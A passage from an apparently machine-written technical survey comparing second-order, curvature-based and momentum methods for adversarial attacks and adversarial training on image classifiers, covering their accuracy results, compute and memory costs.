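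$$H_\sigma = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla f(x+\delta)^\top\right].$$

One can estimate the Hessian of the smoothed function by drawing $n$ noise vectors, computing one gradient for each, averaging the outer products of the noise vectors with their gradients, and making the resulting matrix symmetric. The mean of these gradients is SmoothGrad, which estimates the gradient of the smoothed function, so both estimates use the same samples.

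A single ReLU unit shows how this detects a kink. Let $f(t) = \max(0, t)$ and start at $t = 0$. The slope is 1 for positive noise and 0 for negative noise, and the formula gives $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 4.0 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.40 for $\sigma = 1$, although the second derivative is zero on either side of the kink.

*SmoothHess* proves that, for a piecewise linear function, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to the number of pixel values divided by the square of the allowed error. The constants depend on the network and on $\sigma$, so the theorem doesn't give a specific number of samples.

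A linear function shows how large the error can be. Its true Hessian is zero, but with independent samples the estimate has two spurious eigenvalues of about

$$\pm\frac{\|g\|_2}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 0.01$, $n = 1{,}000$ and a gradient of length 1, they are about ±88. For a step of length 0.1, that false curvature can change the model by 0.44, while the gradient term is at most 0.1. Pairing each $\delta$ with $-\delta$ makes the error cancel exactly for a linear function. *SmoothHess* reports that such pairs can speed up convergence, and an attack should certainly use them.

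The attack minimizes the quadratic model of the predicted class's probability within an L2 limit, which is the problem above with the signs reversed. Its solver keeps only the eigenvectors that account for most of the total eigenvalue size (98% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10) and solves the reduced problem exactly. This discards any part of the gradient outside the span of those eigenvectors. Using the $\lambda$ formula could keep that part with almost no extra computation, since the discarded eigenvalues are treated as zero.

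The table gives accuracy after attack in percent at selected limits. SoftPlus replaces every ReLU with a smooth curve before differentiating.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.75 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.0 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Plain gradient and Hessian | 55.3 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 53.8 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 8.5 |
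| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 51.5 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 48.8 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 48.0 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

Most of the improvement came from smoothing the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.4, this lowered accuracy by 17 points, and adding the smoothed Hessian lowered it by another 2, which is four of the 200 test images. Across the 15 combinations of test set and limit, adding the smoothed Hessian strengthened the attack in 12, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, made no difference in two and weakened it in one.

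The gain is small even though the quadratic model fits the network much better. Adding the smoothed Hessian to SmoothGrad reduced the mean squared error of the predicted logit by a factor of 13 at random points within 0.25 of a CIFAR-10 image. But random perturbations are almost perpendicular to the gradient, while an attack moves largely along it, so a better average fit doesn't necessarily produce a much better attack.

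The best noise levels for the SmoothHess attacks on CIFAR-10, chosen on validation images, also reached well beyond the perturbation limit. Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large, which puts these levels at 1.5 to 4 times the limit. As with SCORPIO, the useful information came from gradients some distance from the original image. All the attacks in the table take a single step from that image, and *SmoothHess* doesn't compare them with PGD, which could use the same gradients to take many steps.

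### Adjusting the radius instead of fixing it

A quadratic model can be accurate near the current image but wrong at the edge of the perturbation limit. Trust-region methods therefore maximize it only within a smaller radius, which they adjust as they go. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to the difference between the correct class's logit and a rival's, which the attack has to lower until the label changes. By default, the rival is the class with the nearest decision boundary, as estimated by DeepFool.

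Each iteration moves the image by the best step within the current radius, then divides the actual change in the logit difference by the change the model predicted:

- If the ratio is above 0.9, the radius grows by a fixed factor.
- If it is below 0.5, the radius shrinks by the same factor.
- Otherwise the radius stays the same.

If the model predicts a decrease of 1, an actual decrease of 0.95 enlarges the next radius, and a decrease of 0.3 reduces it. Unlike many trust-region methods, this method keeps the step even when the prediction was poor. When reducing the radius, the printed algorithm takes the smaller of the reduced radius and the radius's lower limit, but it should take the larger.

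On a ReLU network, the Hessian of the logit difference is zero almost everywhere, so the first-order version takes gradient steps of the current radius. The ratio of actual to predicted change differs from 1 only if the step crosses a kink or clipping shortens it. The attack can thus respond to kinks without computing second derivatives.

The table shows the average L2 perturbation as a percentage of the image's length.

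| Network and test set | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The trust-region attack was up to 37.5 times faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack, with similar perturbations. In these tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack did worse than DeepFool on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner had found the opposite, so the attack's settings may not have suited these networks. Adapting the radius did not consistently improve on a fixed radius that Yao and colleagues had tuned by hand, so its main benefit was avoiding that tuning. On VGG-16, the largest perturbation needed for any image was 3.8% with the adaptive radius and 1.2% with the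 fixed one.

The second-order version is for networks with smooth activations. It solves the L2 problem with the Lanczos method, which multiplies vectors by the Hessian repeatedly and searches for the best step in the small space they span. Yao and colleagues tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and fixed the radius at 1 for both versions. Accuracy in percent after each number of iterations was:

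| Iterations | Fully connected, first-order | Fully connected, second-order | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.63 | 47.84 | 51.51 | 50.96 |
| 2 | 33.70 | 33.37 | 28.17 | 26.97 |
| 3 | 22.24 | 21.49 | 12.45 | 10.73 |
| 4 | 13.76 | 13.30 | 5.53 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 7.39 | 2.61 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

This comparison is one of the cleaner tests of the Hessian's contribution because the first- and second-order attacks use the same objective and radius. The second-order attack lowered accuracy more in every case except the first iteration on the fully connected network, but by at most 1.72 points. Running one more first-order iteration always lowered accuracy further than adding the Hessian did. For example, AlexNet's accuracy was 10.73% after three second-order iterations and 5.53% after four first-order ones.

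An extra iteration may also move the image farther, so the comparison doesn't hold the total perturbation fixed. But the extra iteration needs only one more gradient, while Yao and colleagues say the second-order attack takes significantly more computation.

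## Counting what second derivatives cost at CIFAR-10 and ImageNet size

The memory and compute a second-order attack needs depend on what it stores for each image and how often it runs the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 colour image, the usual ImageNet size, has 150,528. Each value takes four bytes in single precision.

### Memory per image

A full Hessian has one entry for every pair of values:

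$$3{,}072^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 38 \text{ MB}, \qquad 150{,}528^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 91 \text{ GB}.$$

L-BFGS with ten stored pairs keeps 20 vectors of the image's size. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table.

| What the attack stores | One CIFAR-10 image | One ImageNet image | 128 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 12 KB | 0.6 MB | 77 MB |
| Conjugate gradients, four vectors | 49 KB | 2.4 MB | 308 MB |
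| L-BFGS, ten pairs | 0.25 MB | 12 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Gradients of all the logits | 123 KB | 602 MB | 77 GB |
| Full Hessian | 38 MB | 91 GB | 11.6 TB |

These memory requirements are not an obstacle on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao (2026, *FastAT Benchmark*) measured peak memory use of 1.3 GB when training a ResNet-18 adversarially with PGD in batches of 128. Storing ten L-BFGS pairs for such a batch would add 31 MB.

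According to the documentation in a copy of PyTorch's source code on Gemfury, the L-BFGS optimizer needs extra memory equal to the size of the variables times (history size + 1). This formula counts one vector per stored pair, but each pair contains two, so the true figure is nearly double.

In *LP-BFGS attack*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) give the size of the Hessian for a 256 by 256 colour image as 144 GB in binary gigabytes (155 GB in decimal). They change only a limited number of pixel values, which makes full-matrix BFGS practical. With 1,000 values, the Hessian approximation takes 4 MB. They also describe a matrix that maps the chosen values back to their places in the image. Stored in full for a 224 by 224 image, this matrix would take 602 MB, so an implementation should store a list of the 1,000 positions instead.

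Choosing the pixels also takes computation. Zhang and colleagues rank them by integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. With 50 points on the path, the ranking takes 50 gradient computations before the attack begins.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

Many methods need only the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute it exactly without forming the matrix. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes along $v$, and it is also the gradient of a single number:

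$$Hv = \frac{d}{dt}\nabla \ell(x+tv)\Big|_{t=0} = \nabla\left(\nabla \ell(x)^\top v\right).$$

To evaluate the second form, a program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with the fixed vector $v$, and differentiates the result with another backward pass.

One unit of compute here is a forward pass through the network. A backward pass to the pixels takes about one more unit, because it skips the gradients of the weights. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick* puts the double-backward method at four units: one for the forward pass, one for the first backward pass and two for the second, which goes back through both earlier passes. Replacing one backward pass with forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives along $v$ through the network together with the values, lowers the total to three.

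For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the Hessian formula gives another three-unit method:

$$Hv = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)(Jv).$$

A forward-mode pass computes $Jv$, which has one entry per class. Applying the middle matrix takes almost no time, and one backward pass then multiplies the result by $J^\top$.

Measured times are close to these counts in some software and well above them in others. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues timed Hessian-vector products on an A100 GPU in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, an ICLR Blogposts benchmark. In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient for all three architectures they tried. In PyTorch, the ratio was similar for a ResNet-34 but four to five for a vision transformer and a language model, perhaps because they couldn't compile that code. A product also needed two to three times as much memory as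 a gradient. They differentiated with respect to the weights, so the ratios for pixels may differ somewhat.

### Finite differences and rounding

The alternative is a finite difference of gradients with step size $h$, as in SCORPIO. If the attack already has the gradient at $x$, a forward difference needs one new gradient per Hessian-vector product, and a central difference needs two. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts count $N+1$ gradients for $N$ Frank-Wolfe iterations with forward differences and $2N+1$ with central ones, or four and seven for their usual three iterations. In their training runs with batches of 512, the central version took hardly any longer because the two gradients can be computed in parallel.

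Finite differences have two sources of error, and reducing $h$ shrinks one but increases the other. Suppose every gradient entry is accurate to one part in a million, the true second derivative along $v$ is 10, and the third derivative is 100. Rounding adds an error of up to $2\times10^{-6}/h$ to the forward difference, and the change in curvature adds about $50h$.

| $h$ | Rounding error | Error from changing curvature | Total, relative to 10 |
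|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2 | 0.00005 | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 2% |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 5 | 50% |

The best $h$ depends on the length of $v$, so scaling $v$ to length 1 first is safest. Low-precision arithmetic makes the estimate much less accurate. By default, PyTorch has let recent Nvidia processors round the inputs to convolutions to about three significant digits, which makes a small $h$ useless. An attack that needs local curvature should turn that setting off or use an exact Hessian-vector product.

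### How many products a Newton step takes

Conjugate gradients solve $Hv = g$ with one product per iteration. Starting from $v = 0$, with residual $r = g$ and direction $p = g$ (not the class probabilities here), each iteration does the following:

1. Compute $Hp$ and the step length $a = r^\top r / p^\top Hp$.
2. Add $ap$ to $v$ and subtract $aHp$ from $r$.
3. Set the new direction to the new $r$ plus the old $p$ times the ratio of the new $r^\top r$ to the old.

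In exact arithmetic, the method needs one product per distinct nonzero eigenvalue, which means at most nine for a ten-class ReLU network. In the three-class example with unequal rivals, the first product gives $(0.012, 0.033, 0)$ and the second gives the exact answer, $(0.125, 0, 0)$.

On ImageNet the limit is 999 products, but with damping far fewer are enough. If the largest eigenvalue is 200 and the damping term is 2, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after damping is about 100, and the standard convergence bound guarantees an error below 1% after 27 products. If the damping term is 0.02, the ratio is about 10,000 and the same guarantee requires about 265 products. On a smooth network, the solver also has to check the sign of $p^\top Hp$, because if it is negative, the quadratic model has no minimum and the method no longer applies.

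### Ten classes make the exact Hessian cheap

A ReLU network needs no solver, because the probabilities and the logit gradients determine the whole Hessian. Reverse-mode differentiation builds the matrix $J$ of logit gradients one row at a time, as PyTorch's documentation explains, so on CIFAR-10 computing $J$ takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, and storing it takes 123 KB.

That is 11 units of computation, compared with 40 for 20-step PGD, so computation alone cannot explain why second-order attacks have done poorly on CIFAR-10. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) says the Hessian makes second-order methods computationally prohibitive for large-scale problems. This is fair for ImageNet, where the exact matrix takes 1,000 backward passes and 602 MB per image, but not for a ten-class ReLU network.

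Even on ImageNet, approximating the curvature can take much less computation and memory. A class with probability $p_i$ adds at most $p_i$ times its squared logit slope to the curvature, so classes with negligible probability usually add little. If 20 classes share nearly all the probability, 20 backward passes and 12 MB should be enough. Those classes may change as the attack alters the image, so the attack has to update the list.

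A smooth network has no such shortcut because its logits are nonlinear in the input. Building its full Hessian takes one Hessian-vector product per pixel value, or 3,072 on CIFAR-10. This takes little time for smaller images. Parker and colleagues' MNIST run spent about 0.08 seconds per iteration on Hessians.

### Line searches and batches

Quasi-Newton methods avoid Hessian products but usually need a line search. The version of L-BFGS in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* tries the full step first and accepts a step length $\alpha$ along the direction $d$ only if it meets both Wolfe conditions. The first is the sufficient fall in the objective that L-BFGS-B also requires. The second requires the slope to have flattened:

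$$\nabla F(x+\alpha d)^\top d \ge \beta\, g^\top d, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

The curvature condition guarantees a usable curvature pair because $g^\top d$ is negative, so $s^\top y \ge \alpha(\beta-1)\,g^\top d > 0$. Testing both line-search conditions takes a forward and a backward pass per trial. SciPy's L-BFGS-B allows up to 20 trials per iteration by default, according to a copy of its source code at Lysator, though most iterations need only one or two.

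Batches complicate this because each image needs its own step length. Suppose a step of length $\alpha$ along each image's own direction changes one image's loss by $-\alpha + \alpha^2/2$ and another's by $-\alpha + 5\alpha^2$. Their best step lengths are 1 and 0.1, while the best shared length is 0.18, which gives each image only a third of its possible decrease. At a shared length of 0.3, the second image's loss rises by 0.15, but the total loss still falls, so a line search on the total could accept the step.

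Using a separate step length for each image fixes that, but the batch still has to wait for its slowest image. If each trial succeeds with a probability of 90%, a single image needs 1.1 trials on average, while a batch of 128 needs about 2.9. Similarly, a few difficult images at the end of the attack keep the whole batch running unless the program removes the finished images.

Gradient attacks mostly avoid both problems. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found that nearly all the best ones normalize the gradient or project it linearly, so the step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. An attack can then move every image by a scheduled amount without testing the loss first. A trust-region attack also suits batches fairly well, since it evaluates one step per iteration and adjusts each image's radius afterwards.

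### One solver per image, or one for the batch

The simplest implementation attacks one image at a time. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* passes the image to SciPy's L-BFGS-B, stores 15 pairs and converts gradients to double precision, so the history takes 36 MB for an ImageNet image. Attacking images singly leaves much of a graphics processor idle. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on a V100, PGD with 1,000 steps took 10 seconds at a batch size of 1 and 282 seconds at the usual batch size of 128. If those times are per batch, as the processor's speed suggests, one step took 10 milliseconds for a single image and 2.2 milliseconds per image in a batch. The two tests may have used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

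If one L-BFGS optimizer minimizes the total loss over a whole batch, the dot products in its two-loop recursion sum over unrelated images. PyTorch's implementation allows this because it treats all the variables as one long vector.

Suppose two one-pixel "images" have curvatures 1 and 100, a gradient of 1 each, and one stored pair, $s = (1, 1)$ and $y = (1, 100)$. Separate solvers find the exact Newton steps, 1 and 0.01. A shared solver gives 0.039 and 0.020, so the first step is 25 times too short and the second is twice too long. Real batches are harder because they have more curved directions. One CIFAR-10 image has at most nine within a linear piece, which ten pairs could nearly cover, but 128 images have up to 1,152.

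A correct batched version stores the pairs in an array with one row per image. It computes every dot product, step length and stopping test separately for each image, and rejects unusable pairs image by image. With ten pairs, the recursion takes about 6 million multiplications for an ImageNet image, compared with about 4 billion for a forward pass through a ResNet-50. Batch normalization must be in evaluation mode, because in training mode each image's loss depends on the other images.

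### What each attack costs next to 20-step PGD

All the figures in the next table are calculated from pass counts. The last column estimates the time for a CIFAR-10 training run that attacks every image once per epoch for 100 epochs. A training step takes about three units because it also needs the gradients of the weights. One-step FGSM adds two, for a total of five units per image. Pan and Yao measured 1,902 seconds for such a run (with random starting points), or 380 seconds per unit.

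| Attack on one CIFAR-10 image | Units | Relative to 20-step PGD | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 hours |
| Quadratic model, three Frank-Wolfe iterations, forward differences | 8 | 0.2 | 1.2 hours |
| Exact Newton or best L2 step from logit gradients (ReLU) | 11 | 0.3 | 1.5 hours |
| 20-step PGD | 40 | 1 | 4.5 hours |
| Newton step, ten exact products | 42 | 1.1 | 4.8 hours |
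| Trust region, five steps with ten products each | 210 | 5 | 23 hours |
| L-BFGS-B, one run of 150 iterations | 300 | 7.5 | 32 hours |
| L-BFGS-B, full search of 3,000 iterations | 6,000 | 150 | 26 days |
| Carlini-Wagner, 5,000 steps | 10,000 | 250 | 44 days |
| Full Hessian from 3,072 products | 12,290 | 307 | 54 days |

The L-BFGS-B rows assume one trial per line search, so their counts are minimums. The Carlini-Wagner row uses the defaults in CleverHans' attacks module, which allow up to 1,000 steps for each of five values of $c$. The rows with exact products assume four units per product. Keeping the first backward pass in memory and reusing it at the same image would roughly halve those rows' counts.

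At ImageNet size, most of the ratios stay the same because the compute for every pass grows by the same factor. The main exception is the exact step from logit gradients, which rises to 1,001 units, 25 times as much as 20-step PGD. Training on it would take about 23 times as much compute as training on PGD.

Older timings also show that L-BFGS is slow. On a 2015 laptop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 10 to 180 milliseconds for FGSM on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The 2013 L-BFGS attack took more than 140 times as long on each network, so it took at least as long as seven runs of 20-step PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the attack "quite slow" and recommend iterative gradient attacks, with around 40 steps, as a compromise between speed and success. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark does not include L-BFGS, so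 it provides no newer timings.

Pass counts predict run times only roughly. In the same benchmark, one implementation of APGD took 712 seconds for 775 forward and 755 backward passes, while PGD took 282 seconds for 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack also waste a backward pass at every step by differentiating two logits separately instead of differentiating their difference once.

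Counts predict running time better when the gradients are repeated within a single program. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models training time on MNIST as a fixed time per epoch plus an added time for each PGD step. Its published comparisons imply a fixed time of about 5.5 seconds and 2.6 seconds per step, so an epoch with 20-step PGD would take about ten times as long as one of ordinary training.

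Pan and Yao's benchmark also includes a training method that really does use second derivatives. GradAlign trains on one-step attacks and penalizes disagreement between the gradients at neighbouring points, so updating the weights means differentiating those gradients again. Their measured times and memory were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 memory | Tiny-ImageNet time | Tiny-ImageNet memory |
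|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB | 8,129 s | 4.56 GB |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB | 28,575 s | 4.47 GB |

GradAlign took three times as long as plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64, it took more than four times as long and was also slower than PGD training. Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD training used. If they used ten, a common choice, then at 380 seconds per unit the training would have taken 8,750 seconds instead of the 6,954 they measured, and the cost table's estimates for longer training runs are probably somewhat too high.

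## Estimating curvature from gradients the attack already has

Adversarial training with a single-step attack computes two gradients for every image, one to build the adversarial example and one to update the classifier's weights on that example. If the program extends the second gradient calculation back to the pixels, the difference between the two pixel gradients shows how the slope of the loss changes along the attack, with almost no extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues use this in SORA, a training method that adjusts the length of its attack steps. Several ordinary attacks also reuse past gradients or loss values, but not all of them get information about curvature that way.

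### Catastrophic overfitting and PertAlign

In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD, while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or rises. Teymourian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM until this happened. Its accuracy under FGSM was then 38% at a perturbation limit of 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, while its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at all three. The loss along the FGSM direction rises and then falls, and the full-length training step goes past the peak.

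PertAlign is a warning signal for this. Let $g$ be the gradient at the starting point (the image plus random noise), $d = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ the direction of the attack, and $g'$ the gradient after a step $\alpha d$. PertAlign is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $g'$. For small steps $g' \approx g + \alpha Hd$, which gives

$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hd)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

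where $(Hd)_\perp$ is the part of $Hd$ perpendicular to $g$. The parallel part drops out because it changes the length of the gradient but not its angle.

PertAlign can therefore miss the curvature that matters most for choosing a step length. If $g = (1, 1)$ and $g' = (0.6, 0.6)$, the slope along $d$ has fallen by 40%, but PertAlign is still 1. If $g' = (1.4, 0.6)$, PertAlign falls to 0.93 although the slope along $d$ hasn't changed.

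PertAlign still worked as an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The similar measure that GradAlign uses dropped at about the same time but needs an extra gradient.

### A step length from two slopes

To set its step length, SORA uses the ratio of the two slopes along $d$ instead of the cosine:

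$$v = \frac{d^\top g'}{d^\top g} = \frac{d^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

Suppose the two gradients are a distance $\alpha_0$ apart. A straight line through the two slopes reaches zero at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}.$$

This is a secant step in one dimension, the same calculation as in the quasi-Newton example with $e^x - 2x$. If the slope is 10 at the start and 6 after $\alpha_0$, then $v = 0.6$. The slope falls by 4 over each $\alpha_0$, so it should reach zero at $2.5\,\alpha_0$, where the loss peaks. SORA also caps the step at $2\varepsilon$. If $v$ is 1 or more, the slope has not fallen and there is no peak ahead, so SORA uses the cap.

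SORA departs from this derivation by fixing $\alpha_0$ at 0.02, or about 5/255. A secant step needs the actual distance between the points where the two gradients were computed. SORA draws its actual step sizes at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$, separately for each pixel value. When $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha^*$ is at its cap, they average 0.031. If the slope ratio over that distance is 0.6, the secant line reaches zero at 0.078, but SORA's formula gives 0.05. Teymourian and colleagues say that fixing the numerator does not affect the validity of the proof as long as the numerator is small, but it does change the result and makes the rule a heuristic based on the secant step. With these settings, SORA shortens its steps only when $v$ falls below 0.68.

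SORA also takes the ratio from other images. It keeps a moving average in which each new batch has a weight of 5%, and applies the resulting $\alpha^*$ to every image in the next batch. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by pointing out that catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once.

If SORA used the exact Hessian at the starting point, it would always use the cap on a ReLU network, because the cross-entropy never curves downwards within one linear piece and the ratio would therefore always be at least 1. SORA can detect a peak on such a network only because it takes its second gradient far enough away to be in a different linear piece.

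### What the step rule contributed

The table shows robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. PathMNIST contains small images of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST contains images of kidney cells. The perturbation limit is 3/255 on TissueMNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. N-FGSM is a variant of FGSM that starts from stronger noise and does not clip the total perturbation to the limit.

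| Training attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| FGSM with random starts | 42.48 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 21.75 | 1.90 | 48.15 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 21.56 | 35.54 | 47.06 |
| 2-step PGD | 42.30 | 20.72 | 40.84 | 46.75 |
| 10-step PGD | 46.15 | 22.88 | 50.70 | 48.56 |

SORA and N-FGSM perform about equally well except on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM collapses. On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%, but SORA's figure comes from a single run.

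The curvature estimate can't explain SORA's result on CIFAR-10, because the step stayed at the cap after a few early batches. Changing $\alpha_0$ from 0.01 to 0.05 left accuracy under 10-step PGD between 48.2% and 48.9%. On PathMNIST, however, removing the step-size rule lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Raising $\alpha_0$ to 0.05, which makes the step reach the cap far more often, lowered it to 19.9%.

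SORA takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, the same as FGSM training, while 10-step PGD takes 11 of each. ELLE, which penalizes departures from linearity, took about twice the time and three times the memory of SORA and reached 34.60% on PathMNIST. Training on 2-step PGD takes three passes of each kind and did better than SORA on PathMNIST, so when there is enough compute for the extra passes, stepping along the second gradient was more effective there than extrapolating from it.

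All of this concerns training. SORA's attack is designed to be quick and random, and Teymourian and colleagues do not propose it as a stronger attack for testing a trained classifier.

### A curvature bound on the logits

Another recent addition to fast adversarial training also uses second derivatives, but with respect to the logits instead of the pixels. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ from the input Hessian formula is its Hessian with respect to them, and the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is at most 1/2. If an attack changes the logits from $z$ to $z + u$, then

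$$\mathrm{CE}(z+u) \le \mathrm{CE}(z) + u^\top(p - e_y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|u\|_2^2.$$

Suppose the first class is correct and an attack changes the earlier logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 3 and 1. The original loss is 0.17, the linear term adds 0.27 and the quadratic term adds 0.50, so the bound is 0.94, compared with a true loss of 0.76.

The bound holds however many kinks the attack crosses, because it depends only on the logits at the attack's start and end. But its curvature constant is the same for every network and image, so the bound doesn't measure how the loss curves in pixel space. You and Lee minimize the bound instead of the usual loss when updating the weights, and leave the attack unchanged. They report that this makes several fast training methods more robust, probably by smoothing the loss.

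### Shortening the step when the loss stops rising

APGD adjusts its step length without comparing gradients at all. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves the step if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
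- The step length did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, it restarts from the best point so far.

The loss from the secant example, $10t - 2t^2$, shows how this step-size rule responds to curvature. Its slope is 10 at $t = 0$ and 6 at $t = 1$, and its peak is at 2.5. Suppose the attack starts at 0 with a step of 4 and no momentum. It jumps to 4, where the slope is negative, then back to 0, and keeps alternating. Only half of its steps raise the loss, so it halves the step size at the first checkpoint. With steps of 2 it alternates between 4 and 2, and with steps of 1 between 2 and 3. After the third halving, it steps from 2 to the peak at 2.5 on iteration 58.

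The secant rule finds the same peak from two slopes only because the loss is exactly quadratic. Each APGD step provides less information, but the method needs no model of the loss and responds to kinks as well as smooth curvature. The adaptive trust-region radius described earlier works on a similar principle.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at several fixed step lengths, including versions with APGD's momentum. The fixed-step version that was most often the strongest used momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$. Averaged over 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, it reduced robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the logit margin and 50.47% with the rescaled margin. APGD reduced it to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Both used the same momentum, so the further drops of 0.8 to 1.9 points come from APGD's step schedule and its restarts from the best point.

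### Momentum and Adam

Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next step. APGD gives a weight of 0.75 to the new gradient step and 0.25 to the last change in the image. Another common version, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), adds up the gradients themselves and steps along the sign of the total:

$$m^{(t+1)} = \mu\,m^{(t)} + \frac{g^{(t)}}{\|g^{(t)}\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{(t+1)})\right).$$

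On a narrow ridge, gradient steps overshoot from side to side, so the gradient component across the ridge keeps changing sign. Momentum accumulates gradients over successive steps. For example, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.9, 0.1)$ add up to $(0.1, 0.2)$, so most of the sideways movement cancels while movement along the ridge builds up. An inverse Hessian would have a similar effect, but momentum doesn't require estimating second derivatives. Taking the sign of the total removes much of this benefit because both coordinates then change by equal magnitudes. Momentum can then help only by changing whether a pixel's value increases or decreases.

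Adam also keeps a running average of each pixel's squared gradient and divides the pixel's step by its square root. This resembles dividing by a diagonal Hessian, but the average measures the gradient's size, not how the gradient changes. A linear loss with gradient $(10, 0.1)$ has no curvature, yet Adam rescales the step to $(1, 1)$.

Under an L-infinity limit with sign steps, even this rescaling has no effect, as with a positive diagonal Hessian. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* that their Adam attack would have the same direction as MI-FGSM if it used the sign. They therefore take steps whose L2 lengths follow a set decreasing sequence, and clip the result to the L-infinity limit.

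Yin and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ten iterations and a perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels. Plain iterated FGSM, MI-FGSM and the Adam attack all fooled the target network, Inception-v3, on every image, so those success rates can't show which optimizer is better. When the same adversarial images were tried on another network, Inception-v4, the success rates were 27.5% for iterated FGSM, 54.3% for MI-FGSM and 60.7% for the Adam attack. The Adam attack also differs from MI-FGSM in its step lengths and in not using the sign of the gradient, so its 6.4-point lead may not come from Adam's scaling.

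### Conjugate gradients without a Hessian

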